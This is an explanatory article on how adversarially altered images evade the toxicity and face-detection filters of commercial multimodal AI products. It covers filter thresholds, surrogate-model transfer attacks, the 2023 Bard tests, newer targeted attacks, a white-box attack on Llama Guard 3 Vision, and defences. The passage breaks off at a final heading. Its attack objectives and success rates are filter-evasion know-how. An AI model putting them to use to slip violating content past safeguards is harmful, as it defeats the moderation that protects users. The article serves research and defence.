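# Attacks on the content-moderation and face-detection filters of commercial multimodal AI products

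## The filters around a multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes or produces images as well as text. Companies that sell access to these models add filters, which are separate components that block or allow inputs and outputs. Some filters detect sexual, violent or hateful content (known as toxicity detection). Others detect faces, because vendors restrict what their products may do with pictures of people. Amazon, Google and OpenAI also offer filters as standalone services, which other companies use to screen content on their own websites and apps.

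Security researchers test these filters by altering images and checking whether the decision changes. How much they learn depends on where the filter is placed in the system, what it returns and who sets its cut-off.

### One photograph on its way through a product

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of two people on a beach and asks for a version in which it is snowing.

In the simplest arrangement, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes formally, a filter checks the photograph and the typed request before the main model receives them. If the filter returns "safe", the request goes on to the model; if it returns "unsafe", the product rejects the request and shows the user an error message that names the kind of rule broken. The filter can't inspect the model's answer, because none exists yet. If a product checks pictures and text separately, neither check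 can catch a meme whose picture and caption are harmful only in combination.

The main model runs next. It has the photograph, the request and the earlier conversation, and it can decline the request itself. This is a model refusal, which the user sees as an ordinary reply and which can be hard to tell from a filter's block from outside. Finally, an output filter checks the finished picture. It can catch problems that weren't evident in the upload or the request, such as unrequested nudity added by the generator. If it blocks the picture, the user waits for one but doesn't get it.

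ChatGPT's filters are arranged differently. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a system card (the safety report that a vendor publishes with a product), ChatGPT refuses requests that break policy before they reach the image generator. For the remaining requests, a separate multimodal model checks all the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the final picture before the user sees it, and can stop the request at either point.

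OpenAI has changed this design more than once. When it launched 4o image generation in March 2025, the chat model was the first line of defence, and text and image classifiers could then block the generator (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a checking model trained to reason about content policies, and the 2.5 card adds that the model also reasons about the intent behind a prompt. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6. A test result from one of these versions is weak evidence about the next. Video gives the filters more to cover. OpenAI's *Sora 2* card says that the company runs safety models on material including prompts, output frames, audio transcripts, scene descriptions and users' comments.

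All this applies to OpenAI's own app. Developers who build on its models can request moderation scores along with each answer. OpenAI's moderation guide explains that the model still generates its answer as usual and the developer decides what to do with the scores, so a blocked user reads whatever message the developer wrote. The guide also mentions two gaps. If an app streams an answer word by word, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, when the user may already have read most of it. If the moderation step fails, the response contains an error in place of the scores, and a developer who forgets to check for it may let the content through unexamined.

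### From pixels to a decision

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. An image classifier usually starts by shrinking the picture to a fixed size. At 448 by 448 pixels that leaves 602,112 numbers. The classifier's layers multiply and add these, over and over, until one number per category remains. Call it *z*. A standard formula then squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

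*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. The multipliers come from training. People label many images as violating or harmless, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the multipliers until violating images tend to score high.

That procedure does not by itself make the score a probability. Vendors can calibrate the scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of the images that score 0.8 break the rule. OpenAI claims in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) to have done this for omni-moderation, the filter it offers to developers.

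The score does not yet block anything. For that the filter needs a threshold, *t*, and it blocks when *s* is at least *t*.

In an invented example, a nudity filter scores ten photographs. Five break the rule on nudity and score 0.97, 0.91, 0.78, 0.62 and 0.41. The other five are harmless: a painted nude scores 0.83, a beach photograph 0.55, a wrestling match 0.35, a plate of roast chicken 0.12 and a car park 0.04.

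| Threshold | Violating images blocked | Violating images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the painted nude scores higher than three of the violating pictures. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the filter makes, and reducing both kinds would take a better classifier. An answer to *Rekognition reporting moderation labels mis classifications* on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post, advises customers that a low threshold favours recall (the share of violating content that the filter catches) and a high one favours precision (the share of blocked content that really was violating).

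The example also makes the filter look better than it would on real traffic, because half of its pictures are violating. Suppose instead that one upload in a hundred is violating. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented filter catches 80% of violating images and wrongly blocks 40% of harmless ones, so out of 10,000 uploads it would stop 80 violating pictures and 3,960 harmless ones. No company could sell a product that blocked so many harmless pictures, so a filter for the general public needs a far lower rate of false alarms. The easiest way to get one is to raise the threshold, which lets more violating content through.

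The threshold also determines how far an attacker has to lower a picture's score. With a threshold of 0.5, the picture that scores 0.62 will pass if an attacker lowers its score by a little over 0.12. Its score doesn't have to be as low as that of a car park. The picture that scores 0.41 passes unaltered, so it is an ordinary miss rather than an attack.

### Three ways to build a filter

The oldest design is the task-specific classifier, a network that a developer trains for one job and a fixed list of categories, such as Yahoo's 2016 nudity detector. These classifiers are small and fast, but each new rule requires new labelled images and more training. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common criticism that such classifiers cover only part of a platform's policy and consider little context.

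A cheaper route starts from a general image encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to turn an image into a list of a few hundred numbers, called a vector, in such a way that a picture and a sentence that fits it get similar vectors. A developer can leave CLIP as it is and train only a small classifier on top. In the simplest case, with **v** for the image's vector, **w** for a list of learned weights and *b* for a constant, that classifier is a single line:

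*z* = **w** · **v** + *b*

The data project LAION released a filter built on CLIP in 2022. Adding a category means training another small layer while leaving the encoder unchanged. But the small classifier receives only the encoder's vector, so it can't use any information the encoder dropped. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), a report from engineers at the Chinese company Hello Group, describes CLIP-style encoders as often too coarse for distorted text and forged images. The engineers give this as background to their own choice of encoder, so it is more an informed opinion than a finding. Anyone, including attackers, can also download CLIP.

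A guard model is a language or vision-language model that developers train to act as a filter. It takes the image and the text together and writes out its verdict. Shi and colleagues put it as

*G*(*I*, *T*) = (*y*, *c*)

where *I* is the image, *T* the text, *y* either "safe" or "unsafe", and *c* the category of rule broken. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an open guard model from Meta, might return "unsafe, S1: Violent Crimes". Developers can tailor the list of categories to their own product. The written verdict hides the threshold without getting rid of it: inside, the model assigns a probability to the word "unsafe", and it normally writes that word when the probability beats the alternatives.

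Guard models cost more to run because every check means running a language model. Zhang and colleagues kept theirs to about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) because they judged very large models too slow and expensive for a big social platform's traffic. They report an average recall of 94.38% over seven of their company's moderation tasks. That figure comes from the company's own data, and recall doesn't count false alarms, so it isn't enough to show that the filter is good. Their handling of image size is also relevant to the other designs. Shrinking every picture to 448 by 448 pixels erases small details, such as a watermark in a corner, so their system cuts a large picture into as many as 12 tiles and adds a reduced copy of the whole.

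The designs overlap in practice. OpenAI built omni-moderation on GPT-4o, a large multimodal model. Shi and colleagues count omni-moderation as a guard model, but it returns scores as a classifier does. Alecci and colleagues point out that neither Amazon nor Google discloses enough to establish what kind of model its service uses.

### What three commercial services return

Omni-moderation is free for developers. For each input, it returns an overall verdict called "flagged". For each category, it also returns a yes or no, a score from 0 to 1, and whether the score applies to the text, the image or both. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

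The guide lists 13 categories for omni-moderation, but only six work on images: violence, graphic violence, sexual content, and three kinds of self-harm content. Harassment, hate, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors are text-only. (OpenAI has a separate image classifier for sexual content involving minors, open to approved organisations, and tells developers never to send known or suspected abuse material to omni-moderation.) If a developer submits an image with no text, every unsupported category gets a score of 0. A picture of a racist caricature therefore gets a 0 for hate because the service does not check images for hate. A careless tester could easily record that score as a failure to detect hate, or a careless developer could take it to mean that the image contains none.

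Amazon Rekognition arranges its moderation labels in a tree. According to the *ModerationLabel* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, each label is returned with its name, its parent's name, its level in the tree from 1 to 3, and a confidence from 0 to 100. "Blood & Gore" sits under "Graphic Violence", which sits under "Violence". Unless the developer sets a different threshold, the service returns only labels with a confidence of 50 or more, so a picture that reaches 49 and one that reaches 2 both come back without a label. The response also includes AWS's version number for the underlying model, which helps in dating a test.

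Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. For each, SafeSearch returns a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely" rather than a number. Google once offered numeric confidences too, but now marks those fields as deprecated. The medical and spoof categories don't describe harms in the ordinary sense. "Medical" marks a medical image, and Google Cloud's *Class SafeSearchAnnotation (3.15.0)* defines "spoof" as the likelihood that someone modified a picture to make it look funny or offensive. SafeSearch has no category for hate or self-harm.

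| | OpenAI omni-moderation | Amazon Rekognition | Google Cloud SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories for images | 6 of 13 | Tree of labels on three levels | 5 |
| Strength of a finding | Score from 0 to 1 | Confidence from 0 to 100 | Five named steps |
| Overall yes or no | Yes ("flagged") | No | No |
| Default cut-off | Inside the "flagged" verdict | 50 | None |

For two of the three services, someone other than the vendor has to turn the output into a decision. Alecci and colleagues, who tested all three, counted a picture as unsafe if Rekognition returned any label or SafeSearch rated a relevant category "likely" or higher. These rules are sensible, but a company that acts only on Rekognition labels scored above 80 runs a different filter from the one they tested. OpenAI also asks developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic grounds for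 blocking.

The vendors also handle model updates differently. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind omni-moderation and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. Developers can request the version dated 26 September 2024, which OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists beside the "latest" one. Google's coarse steps are meant to keep results stable when the model changes, according to Google Cloud's *Likelihood* page.

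Amazon changed some of its content-moderation labels when it moved from version 6.1 to version 7 in 2024. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* maps the old labels to the new ones. Amazon removed the top-level label "Suggestive" and split its contents between "Swimwear or Underwear" and a label for non-explicit nudity and kissing. It also moved explosions from "Visually Disturbing" to "Violence". An app that blocked everything under "Suggestive" and did not update its code would have stopped blocking any of it, with no attacker involved.

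### Altered images and what they are for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the classic case the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers write the altered image as the original plus a perturbation δ, and they cap the perturbation with a budget, ε:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol on the left stands for the largest change to any single colour value. A common limit is ε = 16/255, which means that each red, green or blue value in every pixel may rise or fall by at most 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a red value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255, where the scale ends.

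It may seem odd that such small changes can overturn a verdict. The reason is that there are so many of them. Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each of the 602,112 colour values (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) by a weight of 0.0001, positive for some values and negative for others, and adds up the results to get *z*. Changing one value by 16/255 moves *z* by about 0.000006, which is nothing. Changing all of them, each in whichever direction lowers *z*, moves it by

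602,112 × 0.0001 × 16/255 ≈ 3.8

An image with a *z* of 2 (a score of 0.88) drops to a *z* of about −1.8 (a score of 0.14). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift *z* by around 0.005. Real classifiers are more complicated, but for small changes to an image, many behave similarly enough that the same arithmetic applies.

Many edits exceed this kind of budget. Inverting a picture's colours changes a pixel value of 250 to 5, far more than 16/255 allows, yet a person can still tell what the picture shows. Alecci and colleagues studied visible edits like this, and for the adjustable ones, such as blur and noise, they limited the distortion using a measure of structural similarity. They also use ε for the strength of an edit, such as the radius of a blur, so their values are not comparable with 16/255.

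To work out which way to change each pixel, an attacker needs the model's weights or some substitute for them. In white-box testing, the tester has the weights. Shi and colleagues assume this access, which is realistic for guard models that anyone can download. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the model's answers, which is normal with a commercial service. Alecci and colleagues worked this way and sent about 600,000 queries.

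Black-box access varies in how much it tells a tester, though. Omni-moderation's scores show small changes after an edit, such as a drop from 0.88 to 0.80. SafeSearch shows a change only when the picture moves from one step to the next, and a consumer app may show only an error message.

The word "attack" covers altering images for several purposes. The most familiar is to get violating content past a filter. Another is to make a filter block something harmless. Shi and colleagues imagine a competitor who posts faintly altered landscapes and pet photographs online, so that an image-editing service rejects requests from people who later upload them. An attacker can also target the main model instead of the filters, for example to make it describe a dog as a toaster. Every filter may then work as its vendor intended, because the picture is harmless and the answer, though false, is harmless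 too.

Success should be measured by missed content, false alarms or wrong descriptions, depending on the purpose. An attack that defeats one component may not defeat the whole product. Even if a violating picture gets past the upload check, the main model still has to answer, and the answer has to pass the output check.

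## Attacks prepared on stand-in models and the 2023 tests of Google's Bard

Vendors don't publish the weights of their filters, so an attacker usually alters a picture until it fools a public stand-in model, which papers call a surrogate, and then uploads it to the closed product. If the picture fools the closed model too, the attack has transferred.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested attacks prepared on stand-in models against Bard, the chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in 2024. They first tried to make the main model misdescribe pictures. They also found that Bard had one filter that rejected pictures with human faces and another that rejected violent, bloody or pornographic pictures, and they attacked both.

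### Why a picture that fools one model can fool another

The same very simple classifier has 602,112 colour values and a weight of plus or minus 0.0001 on each. An attacker who knows the weights can lower *z* by about 3.8 at a budget of 16/255. If the attacker knows only the weights of a stand-in, the result depends on how often the closed classifier's weights have the same sign. With 60% agreement, 60% of the changes lower the closed classifier's *z* and 40% raise it, so *z* falls by 20% of 3.8, or about 0.76. With 80% agreement it falls by about 2.3, enough to take a picture from a score of 0.88 to one of 0.43. With 50% agreement the changes cancel out. The two models therefore only have to agree somewhat more often than chance, because the small advantage adds up over hundreds of thousands of values.

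The same arithmetic shows why several stand-ins help. Suppose the attacker has three, each agreeing with the closed classifier on 60% of the values and making its errors independently. Following the majority gets 64.8% of the directions right and increases the drop in *z* from 0.76 to about 1.1. With five stand-ins, the drop is about 1.4. Real stand-ins have often learned from similar pictures and share some errors, so each one should add less.

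Dong and colleagues tested attacks on Bard using 20 images. Attacks prepared on a single stand-in encoder fooled it on at most one image, those prepared on two encoders on two or three, and those prepared on all three on four. These counts are tiny, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on six commercial models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Their attack succeeded in 60.0% of cases with one stand-in and 81.4% with three, but only 82.2% with four.

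Why would separately built models agree at all? Many multimodal models read pictures through CLIP or a similar encoder. Nie and colleagues also measured the overlap, using a quantity called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two public CLIP models and two open multimodal models, and compared the resulting vectors:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

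Each row of *X* is one model's vector for a photograph, and the same row of *Y* is the other model's vector for the same photograph, each with its model's average vector subtracted. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when photographs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other, even if one model's vectors are longer. The overlap extended over several late layers, which represent things like "dog" or "street market" rather than edges and textures. Among these, some pairs of earlier layers matched better than the final ones, which most attacks had relied on.

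In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) instead attribute transfer to low-level perceptual features that different architectures share. I don't think the CKA results settle the question, because they come from open models and an outsider can't run the same measurement on a closed one.

Attacks do not always transfer from one model to another. Shi and colleagues report failures between guard models. Zhang and colleagues note that pictures that make a model mistake one thing for another transfer well, but pictures built to make it break its own rules transfer unreliably.

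### Wrong descriptions from Bard and three other chatbots

Dong and colleagues tested Bard from 10 to 15 September 2023, using the version that Google had updated on 13 July. Their main attack starts from a natural image *x*₀ and a set of public encoders *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, and looks for an altered image *x* that solves

maximise Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*₀)‖², subject to ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack moves the picture's vector as far as possible from where it started, in all the encoders together, without changing any colour value by more than ε. It doesn't aim at any particular wrong answer. If Bard's encoder resembles the public ones, its vector moves as well, and the language model then describes the picture from a misleading vector.

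To improve transfer, the researchers combined two existing techniques. The first varies the picture's mix of fine and coarse detail (its frequency content) during the search, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact rendering. The second searches for a perturbation that works on all the stand-in models and still works when the models differ slightly.

In the 2023 tests, researchers altered 100 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale (ε = 16/255), and asked Bard to describe each one. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, not if it gave a wrong colour, miscounted or invented a background detail. They then tried the same altered images on three other products.

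| Product and test date | Wrong, unaltered | Rejected, unaltered | Wrong, altered | Rejected, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 10–15 September 2023 | 0% | 1% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat, September 2023 | 2% | 1% | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot, September 2023 | 4% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4V, 13 October 2023 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

ERNIE Bot is Baidu's chatbot, and GPT-4V was OpenAI's first widely available GPT-4 model with image input. In two of the failures, Bard described a stone castle as two men, and ERNIE Bot described a cup of coffee as a watch.

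Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four products, and it did give the fewest wrong descriptions, with 22 for 100 altered images against 26 for Bing Chat. Bing Chat also rejected 30 of the images after finding noise in them. This noise detection is itself a defence and probably prevented some wrong descriptions. But with rejections included, 56 of the 100 harmless pictures got either a wrong description or none, against 27 for Bard. GPT-4V's higher figure partly reflects vague descriptions of images that Bing Chat would have rejected. Bard rejected five of the altered images but only one of the same pictures unaltered, which suggests that the alterations caused some of its rejections too.

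A second attack used whole public multimodal models as stand-ins and made them more likely to output a chosen wrong sentence. The researchers chose a target sentence because a picture has many correct descriptions, and making one less likely leaves the others available. This attack fooled Bard on only 10% of the images. The researchers' explanation is that vision encoders are similar across products, while the language models in commercial products are much larger than the public ones. The attack only produced wrong descriptions, although The Decoder, a technology news site, presented it as a way to get answers to requests that the model should have rejected.

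### The two filters

The attack on encoders can also be used against toxicity detectors. Dong and colleagues noted that some of these detectors, such as LAION's, are built on CLIP or a similar encoder. If the filter computes *z* = **w** · **v** + *b*, moving the image's vector by Δ**v** changes *z* by **w** · Δ**v**. An attacker who moves **v** far enough may change the verdict without knowing **w**. The attack's objective does not include **w**, so *z* is not guaranteed to fall. But a violating picture starts with a high *z*, and most vectors far from its own presumably belong to harmless pictures.

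The drawback is that the perturbation may also mislead the main model, which processes the same image. A perturbation that makes the filter miss a shooting may also make the main model describe something harmless. The researchers wanted Bard to describe a toxic image correctly, since that is the output the filter is meant to prevent. They expected to find images that passed the filter and were still described correctly, because their attack on descriptions had a fairly low success rate.

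The researchers collected 100 violent, bloody or pornographic images by hand and reported that altered versions of 36% got past Bard's filter. The paper shows examples in which Bard gave inappropriate descriptions, but it doesn't report how many of the 36 descriptions were correct or how many of the 100 images Bard would have rejected unaltered. If Bard would have accepted 10 of the 36 without any alteration, the alteration would account for only 26 of the remaining 90 images, or 29%.

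For faces, the researchers needed a different objective. A face detector proposes many boxes in an image and gives each a confidence that it contains a face. Dong and colleagues took three public face detectors, *D*₁ to *D*₃, and solved

minimise Σᵢ *L*(*S*ᵢ(*x*), 0), subject to ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *S*ᵢ is detector *i*'s face-confidence score, and *L* is a standard penalty for the score's distance from the target of 0, meaning "no face". With that target, *L* equals −log(1 − *S*). A confidence of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3 and a confidence of 0.1 gives about 0.1, so the search concentrates on the detectors that are still confident. An attack succeeded if Bard accepted the photograph and described it.

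The photographs came from two public collections, FFHQ and LFW, with 100 chosen at random from each.

| Photographs | Passed at ε = 16/255 | Passed at ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (1024 × 1024 pixels) | 4% | 7% |
| LFW (250 × 250 pixels) | 8% | 38% |

The paper's figures for faces don't support its claim that both of Bard's filters can be "easily evaded". At 16/255, the limit on pixel changes used everywhere else in the study, Bard still blocked 96 of the FFHQ photographs and 92 of the LFW ones. Doubling the limit lets each colour value change by an eighth of its range, which a person can often see, and Bard still blocked 93 FFHQ photographs. Here too the researchers give no figures for unaltered photographs. If Bard's detector ordinarily missed two or three faces in a hundred, half or more of the 4% of FFHQ photographs that got through at 16/255 would have done so without the attack.

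The LFW result at the larger budget is harder to dismiss, because 30 more of the same photographs got through than at 16/255. Ordinary misses can't explain the increase, but visible noise might. The researchers did not test random noise of the same strength, which would have shown whether the attack was working or the pictures were merely degraded. "Easily" fairly describes the access the attack needed, since all the preparation took place on public models. It also fits someone who has many photographs and doesn't mind which ones get through, but someone who wanted a description of one particular high-resolution portrait would usually have failed.

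Dong and colleagues suggest that attacks work better on lower-resolution images. This is plausible because, if a detector shrinks a 1024-pixel photograph before examining it, averaging neighbouring pixels partly removes a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel. A 250-pixel photograph needs less shrinking, or none. But the comparison involves only two collections, which also differ in other ways. FFHQ consists of Flickr photographs aligned and cropped around the face for training image generators, while LFW consists of older press photographs of public figures, assembled for face-recognition research. The collections differ in sharpness, compression, lighting and the size of the face in the frame, any of which could make a face easier for a detector to miss. At 16/255 the difference is only four photographs, which could be due to chance. Shrinking the FFHQ photographs to 250 pixels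 and repeating the attack would be a cleaner test, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Stronger attacks on newer models

Since 2023 most of this research has focused on the main model, and the attacks have become much stronger. They are now usually targeted, meaning that researchers alter one picture to make the model describe a different picture they have chosen. They ask the model to describe both pictures, and another language model scores how similar the descriptions are. A score of at least about 0.5 out of 1 counts as success.

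By that measure, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, achieved an average success rate of 75.0% on six commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. Their attack matches the two pictures part by part as well as overall, and it varies brightness and colour balance during the search so that the result doesn't depend on one exposure. In a test on 100 pairs, leaving out those variations cut average success from 85.5% to 67.5%. The source pictures were 224 pixels square, much smaller than an ordinary phone photograph.

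Nie and colleagues' attack, prepared on three public CLIP encoders, had an average success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models, ranging from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok 4.3. With perturbations limited to 8/255, half the limit Dong and colleagues had used, it still succeeded 47.7% of the time on average across six of the models. Letting a model reason for longer was not a reliable defence, since high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

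These percentages aren't directly comparable with Bard's 22%. Dong and colleagues accepted any wrong main object, which is easier to achieve than a chosen one. The models also differ, and people may judge a description differently from a scoring model. Results also depend heavily on the similarity score required for success. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the technique from the Bard study and several other older attacks scored 0.0% on six commercial models when the cut-off was 0.9. This shows that the 2023 technique can't reliably make current models describe a chosen picture, though the models may still describe the altered pictures incorrectly.

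Comparing attacks on the same models is more informative. On Jia and colleagues' six commercial models, a 2025 attack called M-Attack had an average success rate of 34.8%, less than half the new attack's rate. Testing those models only with M-Attack would have made them seem far safer than they were. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the attack itself may have been weak.

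Newer models are not consistently safer either. Jia and colleagues ran their attack in August 2026 on five recent models with the same 1,000 pairs:

| Older model | Success | Newer model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The other two were cheaper variants of GPT-5.6, at 55.7% and 59.6%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models did somewhat better than their predecessors, and Google's did somewhat worse. With a different attack, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

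Researchers mostly run tests on this scale through developer interfaces, which may have different filters from the consumer apps. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from the browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which all described the panda in an altered image as a dog. These selected examples show that attacks can transfer to the consumer products, but not how often they do.

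Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich used only existing techniques to find out how much an unsophisticated attacker could do. They altered photographs of ten public figures, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, so that each would pass for one of the other nine. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of the 90 cases, and named the intended wrong person in 22% to 54%. These were failures of face recognition in the main model, so they provide little evidence about face detection. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both decline to identify people in pictures.

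### Has anyone repeated the filter tests?

Nobody can repeat the Bard tests exactly because Google no longer runs that version. The closest thing to a repeat of the toxicity test also comes from Zhang and colleagues, in May 2026. They chose ten explicit images that two commercial nudity detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had flagged with average confidences of 99.5% and 98.4%. Three image generators had also refused to edit any of them. The researchers then made ten altered versions of each image.

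Neither detector flagged any of the 100 altered images. Depending on the set of alterations, the image generator Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro from xAI accepted 84% to 100% of them, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Image 2 accepted 92% to 96%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview accepted 70% to 94%. The researchers checked by hand that the generated pictures had kept the explicit content.

Every original in this study was blocked or refused, which gives it the baseline that the Bard study lacked. The forbidden content also survived into the output, which addresses the worry about spoiled descriptions. But the researchers used 100 versions of ten hand-picked pictures, which are much less varied than 100 different pictures. The two detectors are standalone services rather than filters inside a large chatbot. For the generators, an outsider can't tell whether a filter blocked the originals or the model refused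 them, so the result shows that the product as a whole failed but not which part did.

Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are general-purpose models rather than their vendors' dedicated filters, to judge whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Detection of unsafe images fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The results are still relevant to products like ChatGPT's image generator, in which a multimodal model checks the pictures.

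Alecci and colleagues tested the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google in 2026, but they used simple edits and no stand-in models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the face-detection test. The best public evidence on how well a chatbot's face filter resists a transferred attack is therefore still the September 2023 test, which used 200 photographs.

### Meta's attack on its own guard model

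A vendor can test its filter with full access to the weights, which gives a result close to a worst case. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, on Meta's open guard model of the same name. They altered the image in each of 100 harmful conversations to make the model as likely as possible to output "safe". They attacked both of the model's tasks, judging the user's request (prompt classification) and judging the assistant's answer (response classification).

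| Budget | Harmful requests judged safe | Harmful answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

The often-quoted rise from 21% to 70% in the share of harmful requests missed is correct, but it applies only to requests and to an attacker who has the weights. The guard model already missed 21 of the 100 harmful requests without the attack. Of the 79 it caught, the attack got 49 through, or 62%. The 21% baseline may also understate the filter's usual miss rate, since it missed about 38% of harmful requests on Meta's larger internal test set without any attack.

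In the last row, a budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the picture completely, but 18% of the harmful requests still failed to pass, presumably because the guard model recognized them from the typed text. The model's judgments of answers were much harder to disrupt, because it then relies mainly on the text of the answer and the attacker can change only the image. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check both requests and answers. They describe their results as a reasonable upper bound on what an attacker could do in practice, which seems right for this attack on this model, though a better attack could raise the bound.

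### Defences

Chi and colleagues also recommend adversarial training. It adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce the model's errors on the worst altered version of each training image:

minimise over θ the average of max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *y* is the correct label and *L* measures the error. At each step, the developer finds a perturbation that fools the current model, then trains the model to give the correct answer despite the perturbation.

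Dong and colleagues call adversarial training arguably the most effective defence, but doubt that it suits very large models. It tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary images, and it often takes about ten times as long as standard training because the developer has to run an attack at every step. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may also still fail against a perturbation with a different kind of limit, such as one that changes a few pixels a lot. These objections are weaker for filters than for main models, because a filter with two billion parameters costs far less to retrain than a frontier model and has a narrower task. The loss of accuracy still matters, since it makes a filter miss more content or raise more false alarms.

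Dong and colleagues prefer to clean the picture before any model receives it. One method uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The defender adds random noise to the upload to mask the attacker's carefully chosen changes, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a clean picture. A vendor can add this step without retraining its other models, and can send the same cleaned copy to both the filter and the main model. However, the vendor has to run a generator on every upload, and the reconstruction may lose small details or add false ones.

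Jia and colleagues tested six simpler ways of cleaning a picture against their own attack and the earlier MPCAttack, using 100 pairs of pictures on each of six commercial models.

| Cleaning method | Success of the new attack | Success of MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% | 56.7% |
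| ComDefend (a trained network) | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% |
| DISCO (a trained network) | 58.7% | 38.2% |

The median filter, a decades-old technique that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, worked about as well as the two trained networks. Even against the best method, the new attack succeeded more than half the time. The comparison measures only the attack's success, not how much the cleaning harmed ordinary pictures. An attacker who knows which method a vendor uses could also include it in the search and look for perturbations that survive it. None of the six methods is a diffusion model, so these results don't test Dong and colleagues' proposal.

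A third approach is to make only the encoder robust. The developer trains it so that its vector barely moves under any perturbation within ε, and leaves the small classifiers on top as they are. If the vector can move by at most *r*, then for the simplest kind of classifier on top

|Δ*z*| ≤ ‖**w**‖ · *r*

where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the weight vector. A picture whose *z* lies further than that above the threshold can't slip through, whatever perturbation the attacker finds within the budget. One robust encoder could protect every filter built on it. In practice, training usually makes *r* small against the attacks that the developer tried, without proving that no other attack does better. The encoder also pays the costs of adversarial training, and every filter on top of it inherits any loss of detail.

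Accuracy on unaltered pictures is a poor guide to choosing an encoder. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two open multimodal models, LLaVA and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, while asking them questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision, from the family on which Meta built its guard model, was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack.

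## Face detection: what it guards and how it fails

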